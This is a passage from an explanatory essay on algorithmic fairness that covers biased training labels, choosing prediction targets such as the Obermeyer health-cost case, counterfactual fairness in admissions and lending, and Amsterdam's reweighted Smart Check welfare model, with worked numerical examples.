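Adding people to the training data has similar limits. Ceccon and colleagues, who measured the effects of damaged training data, also tested whether a model does better if a disadvantaged group with biased labels is left out of its training data. They changed a fifth of the group's positive labels to negative, then compared a model trained on everyone with one trained only on the other group. As before, they tested both models on unaltered data.

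Leaving the group out narrowed the gap in true positive rates in six of eight comparisons. The clearest case was the census data grouped by marital status, where the gap narrowed by 13 percentage points. In the other five, it narrowed by 1 to 11 points, less than the typical variation between repeated runs, and in the remaining two comparisons it widened by 2 or 3 points. The results are reasonable evidence that extra records with biased labels may not help, but only weak evidence that leaving a group out is better.

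Training a model only on group A can work, as in the employer's case. If everyone's experience is on file, the model learns from A's accurate reviews that 80% of experienced people and 20% of the others do good work. These scores are also right for B, whose own reviews would suggest 48% and 12%. But the features must mean the same thing in both groups. If B's files omit the experience of half its experienced people, the model will give everyone without experience on file a score of 20%, although 40% of those in B are good workers.

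Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings to justify neglecting inclusion. They recommend saving scarce, carefully labelled records from a disadvantaged group for testing models, because testing on biased labels will not reveal the bias.

They also propose a data bias profile, a short summary of a dataset's likely problems. It has three measures:

- the difference between the groups' shares of the data;
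- how much worse a model separates positives from negatives when the disadvantaged group is involved, as a sign of label bias;
- how well the other features predict group membership.

When researchers deliberately added each kind of bias, the matching measure usually rose while the others stayed about the same, although the measure of label bias barely moved on the COMPAS data. A dataset's profile on these measures can help an organisation choose a remedy. Removing the feature most closely tied to marital status greatly reduced the disparities in the census data, which had strong proxies and signs of label bias, but removing the one most closely tied to ethnicity had almost no effect in an employment dataset where both were weak.

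The profile cannot show that labels are biased. A model may separate one group less well because that group's members are harder to predict, like the people in Hedden's room B. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

### Applications that reveal gender

Choosing features is harder when the input is text. Isley and colleagues studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy from the 2025–2026 cycle. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20 based on essays, transcripts, a résumé and three recommendation letters. The researchers treated these scores as the true labels, then created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of *b* points, with *b* ranging from 0 to 2.5.

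They converted the documents into embeddings, lists of numbers a language model produces to represent text. They left out gender, as an admissions office would probably have to by law, but another model could predict an applicant's gender from the roughly 1,000 numbers with an AUC of 99.6%.

To measure bias, they made a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender. They proved that, for errors that depend only on gender, a model's average preference for the male version is

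preference = baseline + 2*b* × *s*

where the baseline is the preference of a model trained on the true scores, and *s* is how much more likely the male version looks to have come from a man. With these embeddings, *s* was 0.91, so the model inherited almost all of the bias. If the embeddings had contained no trace of gender, *s* would have been 0. When *b* reached 2.5, a programme that admitted the top fifth of applicants by predicted score would have taken almost no women.

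The baseline was −0.64 points, a slight preference for women even without any added bias. Isley and colleagues think the embeddings missed something relevant to admission that is more common among women, such as public service, so the model used gender as a proxy for it. When they added more features, this preference almost disappeared. They suggest that missing information about applicants could also explain why Amazon's experimental hiring model penalised résumés containing the word "women's", which most people blamed on biased hiring records.

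The researchers tried three existing remedies, each of which had drawbacks:

- *Orthogonalization* removes everything related to gender from the embeddings. It pushes the model towards admitting equal shares of men and women, which is unfair to whichever group is better qualified. In the experiment it admitted a lower-scoring class than the researchers' own method and still left moderate bias.
- *Redaction* replaces names, pronouns and similar signs before creating the embeddings. A model could still predict gender from the redacted applications with an AUC of 81.3%, so it could still learn the bias.
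- *Marginalization* averages each applicant's predictions from the male and female versions. The two versions then get the same score, but the averaging also removes the preference that had made up for missing information. The programme would have admitted fewer women and a weaker class than with the researchers' method.

### Scoring against a rubric

Isley and colleagues instead started from what admissions officers say they look for. They worked with the programme's staff to draw up a rubric of 396 items, such as grades in particular subjects, years in different kinds of work and the strength of each recommendation. Most items came from transcripts. A language model extracted the items from the applications, and the researchers trained a model on the results.

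The rubric was a weak predictor of gender, with an AUC of 61.7%. The model treated male and female versions almost the same, however much bias the researchers added to the labels. The classes it admitted were also the most gender-balanced and had the highest true scores.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem explains why. If officers base their scores almost entirely on items in the rubric, then among applicants with the same rubric results, nothing else in the text is related to the true score. Adding the embeddings can then only help the model predict the bias. A model with both the rubric and the embeddings predicted the biased scores better than a model with the rubric alone, but it predicted the true scores worse.

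The test favours the rubric, because the researchers built the rubric from the officers' own scoring guide and then treated the officers' scores as the true label. They therefore repeated the experiment with students who enrolled in 2024, using first-year grades in core quantitative courses as the true label instead. The rubric again selected students with better grades than the embeddings did, and adding bias changed the balance of men and women much less with the rubric. The rubric was also robust to an added bias in favour of white applicants.

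The rubric gave much less protection when the bias favoured people with certain qualifications. The researchers added points for applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, and took points from everyone else. The rubric includes an applicant's subject, so the model learned to overvalue those three. It still treated male and female versions of the same application alike, so an audit that only swapped names and pronouns would have found nothing wrong. But the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew, and eventually dropped below that of the class chosen using embeddings.

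Isley and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A good rubric takes a lot of time and expertise, and people may disagree about what belongs in it, such as how much leadership experience should count. They tested only one programme and used only one family of language models to extract the items. Leaving out group membership also prevents the model from using it where it would improve predictions, as it did for colorectal cancer.

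## What should the adjusted model predict instead?

Better features help little if a model's target, the quantity it predicts, is the wrong one. The best-known example is using predicted medical costs to choose patients for extra care.

### A health model that predicted spending

Health systems use predictive models to choose patients for care management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, these models assess about 200 million people in the United States every year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of the most widely used. Researchers can usually study a commercial model only from the outside, but this team had the model's inputs, target and scores, and the patients' later medical records.

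The study covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, which included diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

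At the 3% cutoff, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The model had almost no bias in predicting costs, which was its target. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, so even a perfect prediction of costs would have ranked them too low. Everyone in the study had insurance, so being uninsured doesn't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poor patients have more trouble getting to appointments or finding time for them, that black patients have less trust in the health system, and that some doctors treat them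 differently.

Doctors made the final decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

### The effect of a new target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same kind of data, again without race. The models differed only in their targets.

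| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illnesses instead of total costs nearly doubled the black share of the highest-risk group. That group still accounted for a large share of costs, because sick patients tend to be expensive to treat.

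The paper's most prominent figure, a rise in the black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different calculation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This measures how unequal the original selection was. It doesn't predict what a new model would achieve, because the swap used illnesses from the year being predicted, and that data wouldn't exist yet when a model made its predictions.

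The company that made the model repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. It found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same features and training process, so the reduction is strong evidence that the target caused most of the bias. When the paper appeared, they were still working on a version for release.

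Later research supports the diagnosis but suggests that changing the target does not remove every difference between the groups. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) measures how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, black and white patients differed greatly on this measure when the target was cost, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the target was chronic illness. Among lower-risk patients, the groups differed whatever the target.

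### Four candidate targets

A count of illnesses is only one possible replacement for cost. An organisation that distrusts its observed labels could choose among at least four kinds of target.

| Target | Question for a care programme | Question for an employer |
|---|---|---|
| The same outcome, measured better | How ill will this patient be? | How good will this person's work be? |
| The outcome without past discrimination | How ill would this patient have been with equal access to care? | How good would this person's work have been after equal schooling? |
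| Gain from the decision | How much illness would the programme prevent? | How much would this person benefit from the job? |
| Merit by stated criteria | Does this patient meet the published conditions for a place? | Does this person have the skills the job requires? |

Choosing an outcome that is measured better is the least controversial option, but it may change what the model predicts. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that builders of criminal risk models often predict arrests for violent offences instead of all arrests, because they believe police record violence more evenly across races. Such a model is trained on cleaner labels, but it no longer estimates a defendant's risk of burglary.

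Removing the effects of discrimination can help people or hurt them, depending on what a high score leads to. Suppose a patient has five chronic illnesses, two of which she would have avoided with better access to care. A programme that predicted what her health would have been without past discrimination would count only three illnesses and give her lower priority for care, although she needs treatment for all five. A job applicant would benefit from the same kind of correction because it raises the applicant's score.

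Predicting gain can also change which patients get priority. Suppose the programme lowers the chance of a hospital admission from 60% to 55% for very ill patients and from 30% to 10% for moderately ill patients. A hundred places would prevent 5 admissions among the very ill or 20 among the moderately ill. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that health systems avoid having to estimate gain by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. Gain is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme, but a health system could give places to a random half of eligible patients and compare the two halves. Ranking patients by gain might still disadvantage those who cannot get to the extra appointments, because the programme would help them less.

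Merit sounds more objective than it is. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the online textbook on fairness and machine learning, argues that a person's merit depends on the goals of the institution that is choosing. For example, an employer could decide to hire whoever will accept the lowest pay, then claim to be perfectly consistent because it treats applicants who would accept the same pay alike.

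### "Success" needs a definition first

Social scientists call a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as health or ability, a construct. A measure has construct validity if it captures the construct it is meant to represent. People must decide what the construct is before they can judge a measure's validity or estimate how many labels are wrong.

Suppose the employer with 1,000 people in each group later learns who did good work and who stayed for five years.

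| | Good reviews | Good workers | Good workers who stay five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| Group B | 300 | 500 | 300 |

If success means good work, the managers underrated 200 people in B. If it means good work for at least five years, the number of good reviews in B is right, and the number in A is 100 too high. The true gap between the groups is zero under the first definition and 10 percentage points under the second. More data on these 2,000 people would not settle which definition to use, because the disagreement is about what the employer should value.

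*Relative notions of fairness* gives a reason to reject the five-year definition. Women who plan to start a family are more likely than their colleagues to take leave or resign. An employer could predict this accurately and turn them down, even though they have built up the same skills as everyone else. The chapter appeals to desert, the idea that people who have made the investments a job normally calls for deserve to be judged on them, even if another measure would suit the employer better. An employer that writes down its criteria, as the university did with its admissions rubric, at least gives applicants something specific to challenge.

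Once an organisation has defined what it wants to predict, it can test a proxy against that definition. Obermeyer and colleagues compared their count of illnesses with blood tests and blood pressure readings, which depend less on a doctor's judgement than a diagnosis does, and found the same pattern. The count also has weaknesses, such as giving an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure.

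A strong overall correlation with need is not enough to justify a proxy. Costs and illnesses were closely related in these data, so checking all patients together would have made cost look like a reasonable proxy for need. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) therefore has hospitals ask whether a model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs before they examine its accuracy.

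### Which proxies are acceptable?

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, propose a test of whether a proxy works equally well for every group. It depends on the direction of cause and effect:

- If the true label causes the proxy, as illness causes medical bills, then people with the same true label should have the same pattern of proxy values in every group.
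- If the proxy causes the true label, then people with the same proxy value should have the same chance of the true label in every group.

Medical costs are a biased proxy for illness because equally ill black and white patients have different bills. A proxy can also be biased because people with the same proxy value go on to have different outcomes. Suppose an employer predicts who will complete a training course, because the course helps people do good work. If 80% of those who complete it in group A go on to do good work but only 60% in group B, perhaps because managers give group B worse assignments, completion is a biased proxy for good work even if the course records contain no errors.

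The direction of causation also affects what an audit can prove. Suppose an auditor uses an unbiased proxy that the true label causes, such as a blood test for an illness, and the model's inputs are related to the test result only through the illness. If black and white patients with the same score have different test results, their rates of illness must also differ. If their test results match, their rates of illness might still differ, because an unreliable test can hide the difference. For a proxy that causes the true label, a match is conclusive but a mismatch is not.

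Mhasawade and colleagues applied these ideas to a synthetic copy of the hospital data. They first trained a model to predict costs without using race. Among patients with the same score, white patients had higher costs and black patients had more illnesses. The researchers then added race to the model, as someone who trusted the cost data might have done to fix it. Costs became nearly equal at the same score, but the gap in illnesses widened.

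Their approach requires at least one unbiased proxy to compare with the others. In the hospital data, they assumed that the count of chronic illnesses was unbiased. They say it is an open question how to recognise a biased proxy without knowing the field well enough to draw up a causal model.

### Counterfactual fairness

A better proxy does not help with historical bias, such as a real gap in work quality that comes from worse schools. An employer that wants to remove the effect of the schools has to estimate how well applicants would do the job if they had gone to better ones.

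Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a definition for this problem. A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. In symbols, for a person in group *a* with features *x*,

P(Ŷ(*a*, *U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(Ŷ(*a*′, *U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every other group *a*′ and every possible prediction *y*. *U* stands for background factors that group membership does not affect, and Ŷ(*a*′, *U*) is the prediction that the same person would get as a member of *a*′. Swapping the group label while keeping the other features fixed is not enough, because a different group might also have meant a different school, income or neighbourhood.

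Checking the definition takes a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature arises. Suppose that an applicant's test score equals *U*, plus 10 points for members of A because of their better schools. An applicant from B has a score of 60. The calculation has three steps, which Kusner and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. *Abduction* works out the background factors from the known facts. This applicant gets no bonus, so *U* is 60.
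2. *Action* changes the group from B to A in the equations.
3. *Prediction* recalculates everything that depends on the group. The score becomes 70.

A model that uses the raw score would give this applicant a different prediction if they were a member of A, so it is not counterfactually fair. A model that uses *U* is counterfactually fair, because *U* is 60 in both cases. It gives the same prediction to someone in B with a score of 60 and someone in A with a score of 70. In most applications, chance also affects the scores, so abduction produces a range of likely values for *U*.

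Under this definition, leaving out group membership can make a model unfair. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that uses car colour without race will overcharge members of that race. If the insurer includes race, the model can separate the two reasons for choosing a red car.

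Kusner and colleagues tested their method on 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades. They believed that race and sex influenced every available feature, so they could not just choose unaffected ones. In one version, they predicted each student's college grades and admission test score from race and sex alone, then used only the differences between the actual and predicted values to predict first-year grades. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex. A second version, which estimated each student's underlying knowledge, had an error of 0.929. These errors are measured against recorded first-year grades, which the researchers thought race and sex had also influenced.

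The method assumes that the background factors have the same distribution in every group, so a model built on them will select the same share of each group, apart from chance. This is the "we're all equal" assumption in causal form, and anyone who rejects it will also reject the correction.

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the definition to models that predict a set of possible outcomes instead of a single one, and *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) applies the same three steps to lending.

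### Objections to counterfactual fairness

Data cannot confirm the causal model. Suppose half the people in group B score 50 and half score 60, while half of those in A score 60 and half score 70. A's better schools might have added 10 points to every pupil's score, or 20 points to weaker pupils' scores and nothing to stronger pupils'. Both explanations fit the scores. Under the first, someone in B who scored 50 would have scored 60 at A's schools. Under the second, they would have scored 70, and should rank above people in B who scored 60. Even randomly assigning pupils to schools could not show which explanation is right, because no pupil can attend both groups' schools.

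Kusner and colleagues accept that such assumptions are generally impossible to falsify, and recommend treating a causal model as provisional. They also describe a way to satisfy several competing models approximately. In the example above, satisfying both explanations exactly would mean giving everyone the same score. Their main reply is that a rule that avoids counterfactuals can miss harm to individuals. A model that harmed half of a group's members and favoured the other half would satisfy a rule based only on the average effect of group membership. Anyone who denied that this was happening would be making a claim about individuals that is just as hard to test.

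Another objection is that it is unclear what it means to change a person's race. Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment used names such as Emily and Lakisha on matched job applications. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), a blog post, reports criticism that counterfactuals of this kind do not match common-sense expectations about how race affects a person's life. A new name on the same résumé changes what an employer sees, but a different race from birth might have changed the résumé itself. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that somebody has to choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge which are closest to the real one. In the test example, changing the applicant's perceived race on the day would leave the score at 60, while changing their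 schooling would raise it to 70.

Kusner and colleagues reply that "race" in a causal model is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. In their view, the experiment with names changes one aspect of race, the employer's perception of it. This defence is reasonable if the builders of a model specify which changes they mean. It is still hard to estimate what a person would have scored after attending the other schools, but doing so does not require imagining a person of a different race.

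Counterfactual fairness may also produce worse results by almost everyone's standards. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) proved in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that when a decision rule satisfies a causal definition of fairness, there is almost always another rule that everyone whose preferences belong to a large and natural class would choose instead.

For example, suppose a lender has money for 100 loans. Each group contains the same two kinds of applicant, with 50 people of each kind, and discrimination has harmed one kind more than the other.

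| | Repayment in group A | Repayment in group B |
|---|---|---|
| First kind | 90% | 60% |
| Second kind | 80% | 70% |

A counterfactually fair lender must give people of the same kind the same chance of a loan, whichever group they belong to. However it divides the money between the two kinds, it makes 50 loans to group B and can expect 75 repayments in total. A lender without this constraint could lend to 45 people of the first kind in group A, 5 of the first kind in B and all 50 of the second kind in B. That makes 55 loans to B and 78.5 expected repayments. Anyone who wants more repayments and more loans to B should prefer this allocation.

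A defender of counterfactual fairness can object that these totals ignore how counterparts are treated. The alternative refuses loans to 45 people of the first kind in B while lending to 45 of their counterparts in A, because discrimination did more damage to the people in B. Someone who believes that counterparts have a right to equal treatment is not trying to maximise repayments or loans to B, so the theorem does not prove them wrong. It does show that enforcing this right makes some outcomes worse, possibly for the group it was meant to protect.

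### A 60% chance or an 80% chance?

Suppose an applicant has a 60% chance of repaying a loan, but would have had an 80% chance if past discrimination hadn't kept them out of better-paid jobs. The bank earns $1,000 if a borrower repays and loses $3,000 if the borrower defaults, so lending is profitable only when the chance of repayment is above 75%.

| 100 loans to such applicants | Repay | Default | Bank's result |
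|---|---|---|---|
| What the 80% figure implies | 80 | 20 | $20,000 profit |
| What will happen | 60 | 40 | $60,000 loss |

If the bank acts on the 80% figure, somebody has to pay the $60,000. The bank's owners could accept the loss, or the bank could charge 1,000 other customers $60 each. A government could guarantee the loans and pass the cost to taxpayers. Forty of the borrowers will default, twice as many as the 80% figure implies, and they may end up with damaged credit records or lose their homes.

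*Relative notions of fairness* relates the question of who pays to three views of equal opportunity. On the narrow view, the bank should treat people who are equally likely to repay in the same way, and owes nothing for past injustice. On the middle view, it should discount differences that injustice has caused, and bear the cost or pass it on. On the broad view, the government should use taxes to prevent such differences from arising, for example by funding better schools. The chapter calls it extreme to expect a bank to make a large loan to someone who cannot repay it, but finds the middle view more reasonable for universities and employers.

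One reason for the difference is that a university or employer can often repair the damage done by discrimination. If a new employee lacks a skill only because nobody taught it, and the employer provides training, an 80% chance of good work may be an accurate forecast. But a borrower's low income usually persists after the bank approves the loan. The bank might still make repayment more likely by offering a smaller loan or a longer repayment period. If that raised the chance of repayment from 60% to 78%, the bank could lend at a profit without basing its forecast on the pretense that the discrimination never happened.

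*Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) describes the aim of counterfactual fairness in lending as excluding information about unfair events from predictions of default. The definition requires the same prediction for this applicant and for a counterpart who suffered no discrimination, but that prediction need not be 80%. Both could get 60%. If the two groups are the same size, Kusner and colleagues' training method would give both about 70%, the average for people with the same background factors. With a threshold of 75%, the bank would refuse both, even though the counterpart has an 80% chance of repaying.

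### Correct the prediction or the decision?

The bank could instead keep the accurate figure of 60% and change its rule for approving loans. If discrimination has lowered the chance of repayment by 20 percentage points for everyone in group B, adding 20 points to their scores approves exactly the same people as lowering their threshold by 20 points. The two methods differ in the number that goes in the records and in who decides how much to compensate for.

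Corbett-Davies and Goel favour accurate estimates of risk. As a starting point, they would treat people with similar risks alike, but they accept exceptions. For example, a bank might use different lending standards for different groups to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. They also insist on choosing and measuring the target carefully, so they do not object to replacing medical costs with a better measure of health. The two positions differ only when the prediction is accurate and the injustice lies in the past.

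Accuracy has practical advantages in lending. A bank that recorded an 80% chance for all 100 borrowers would set aside $60,000 for defaults that will cost $120,000. If it records 60%, it can see that each loan costs $600 on average and consider whether a grant or a smaller loan would help the borrower more. The 80% figure also rests on a causal model that nobody can fully test. If that model is wrong, a bank that keeps the two figures separate will give the wrong amount of help, but it will still know how many borrowers are likely to default.

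People who favor correcting the prediction have a moral argument and a practical one. *Relative notions of fairness* describes the moral argument as a concern about compounding injustice. People who have suffered discrimination get worse decisions because of the harm it did them, and avoiding this may justify a less accurate prediction. The practical argument is that model builders often can't control how others use their models. If a credit agency sends an accurate score of 60% to ten banks, each bank can refuse the applicant and leave the cost of compensation to the other nine. If the agency adjusts the score before sending it, all ten banks receive the adjusted score.

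Legal limits on the use of race do not clearly favour either side. A counterfactual correction, like separate thresholds, requires knowing each applicant's group, because the correction depends on whether a score of 70 includes the 10 points from better schools.

In some cases, predicting a later outcome removes much of the disagreement. According to the same textbook chapter, students from less privileged backgrounds may get lower grades throughout university but do equally well once they start work. If so, a university that predicts success at work can admit more of these students and keep its predictions accurate.

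No such target is available for the loan, and there is a strong case for recording 60%, because the bank and the borrower both bear the consequences of actual defaults. But recording an accurate score does not compensate anyone, and if the bank keeps its threshold at 75% and receives no subsidy, it will refuse all 100 applicants.

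## What happened when Amsterdam debiased a welfare model and used it?

Amsterdam's welfare department had to make most of these choices at once when it began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers read every application for benefits and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, but the applicants may still have had to wait for money.

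The city wanted a model to take over the first screening, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It also wanted the model to be less biased than its caseworkers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and two other newsrooms, reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

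The case is unusually well documented because the city gave reporters the model and its code. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests for city officials to run on the real data. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the officials ran these tests and sent back the totals.

### What the model learned from

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further checks. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how the features produced a score.

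The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. The label recorded whether an application had been "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. The label covered more than fraud, since an investigation can also end with a corrected form or a smaller benefit.

According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than 50% of the training records had the positive label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The records came from past investigations, which covered only people someone had already chosen to investigate, so the model learned from a very different group than the one it would have to screen.

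### Four measures of the first model

In 2022, the city ran the first version on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results by nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
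| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags as a share of people not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

The first row tests demographic parity, the second tests equal predictive value, and the last tests one half of equalized odds. The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by every measure except the false discovery rate. By that measure it was unfair to Dutch applicants, because flags against them were more likely to be mistakes.

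COMPAS produced the same pattern, and the base rates again help to explain it. Dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the share of the group that was not worth investigating, which was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others. The base rates in these data were therefore 47% and 60%. Both are far above 7%, so either these applicants were not typical or caseworkers had been missing most of the cases investigators would have wanted to see.

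### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city decided to equalise the false positive share because needless investigations harm the people investigated, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure gave too much weight to the efficiency of the model's predictions and too little to the model's overall impact on vulnerable groups.

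*The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), a general guide for the city's model builders, contains a decision tree from the University of Chicago that can lead to the same choice. For a model whose interventions can hurt people, the tree offers three measures of false positives. It directs builders to the false positive share if they are concerned about everyone in a group, whatever the actual outcomes. The handbook adds that this measure is useful when little is known about the other outcomes. Staff can calculate it by checking only the people the model flagged, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the others were not worth investigating.

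But the tree leads to these measures only if builders say they trust their labels. If they don't, it leads to counterfactual fairness. Amsterdam's staff had doubts about their labels, so the handbook gave them a reason to question any measure based on errors, including the one the city chose.

Equal false positive shares can also leave a disparity that many people would call unfair. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.70%, the same as the Dutch share, and the base rates had not changed, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

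### Reweighting and the pilot

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data by nationality, using weights of the kind Kamiran and Calders proposed. Investigation-worthy applicants counted for less if they had a non-Western nationality and for more if they had a Western one. For applicants who were not investigation-worthy, the city did the reverse. It did not try to correct for sex or any other characteristic.

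The first model wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities at almost twice the rate of those with Western nationalities. In testing, reweighting made the two rates almost equal. Internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. The city promised in *Researchworthiness*, its public Algorithm Register entry on the model, that the model would treat groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

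The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the city says it began in April. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction.

| Screening | Nationality with more wrong flags | Sex with more wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
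| Reweighted model, in testing | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model increased the number of investigations, which the city had wanted to reduce, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

The City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account in its project overview. It reports that in the final evaluation the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account has more support because the reporters published their data and code, while the city's overview gives no figures. The reporters' data are still imperfect, because the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.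 According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

According to both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot for that reason in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

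### What caused the reversal?

The reweighted model looked fair in testing, but in the pilot its wrong flags fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. The measurements do not show why. Lighthouse Reports attributes the number of flags to the threshold of 0.56, which it says was too low for ordinary applicants.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half the training cases were positive but only 7% of real applicants were, and nothing else differed. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 in the training data. Multiplying these by 0.07/0.93 gives odds of 0.096 among real applicants, or about a 9% chance of being positive. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This is only an illustration, because the 7% is the share of applicants that caseworkers flagged, not the share who should have been flagged.

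A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. Several explanations are possible, but no one has confirmed any of them.

Chance is one possible explanation. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. That gap of 3.3 percentage points is smaller than its margin of error, about 3.6 points either way, so chance could explain it. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the gap would be 6.6 points with a margin of 4.6, and chance would be a much less likely explanation.

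The weights may also have overcorrected for nationality among the 2023 applicants, though they were about right for earlier ones. This could not directly explain the change for women, because the city did not use sex to calculate the weights.

The investigators' own judgements may also have contributed to the pattern for both the caseworkers and the pilot. Suppose caseworkers flag 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 50 in each group are worth investigating. If investigators are harsher on non-Dutch applicants and wrongly confirm 20 of the 50 mistaken flags in that group, the records will show 50 false positives among Dutch applicants and only 30 among non-Dutch applicants. Bias against non-Dutch applicants would then look like bias in their favour. This cannot be the whole explanation, because investigators also checked the first model's flags, and those results showed the opposite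 pattern.

The comparison with caseworkers has the same problem. Every measure the city had of who was worth investigating depended on its own staff, so it could not separate bias in the flags from bias in the labels.

### Two corrections to the published analysis

Lighthouse Reports defines the false positive share and the false positive rate separately, but later uses "false positive rate" for both. For example, it reports that the first model was 30% more likely to wrongly select non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, which is the ratio of the false positive shares (17.68% to 13.70%). The false positive rates differed much more. Among people who were not worth investigating, the model was 70% more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

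The impossibility theorems rule out closing every gap completely, but not narrowing several at once. They therefore don't support the analysis's comparison of fairness to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

The city's figures provide a simple counterexample. If the city had investigated only a random half of the people the first model flagged, three of the four gaps would have halved and the fourth would have stayed the same. A better model could have narrowed the gaps further, for example one that flagged 30% of each group and was wrong about 20% of those it flagged.

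| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, in percentage points | First model | Random half of its flags | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 9.2 | 0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.0 | 3.6 |

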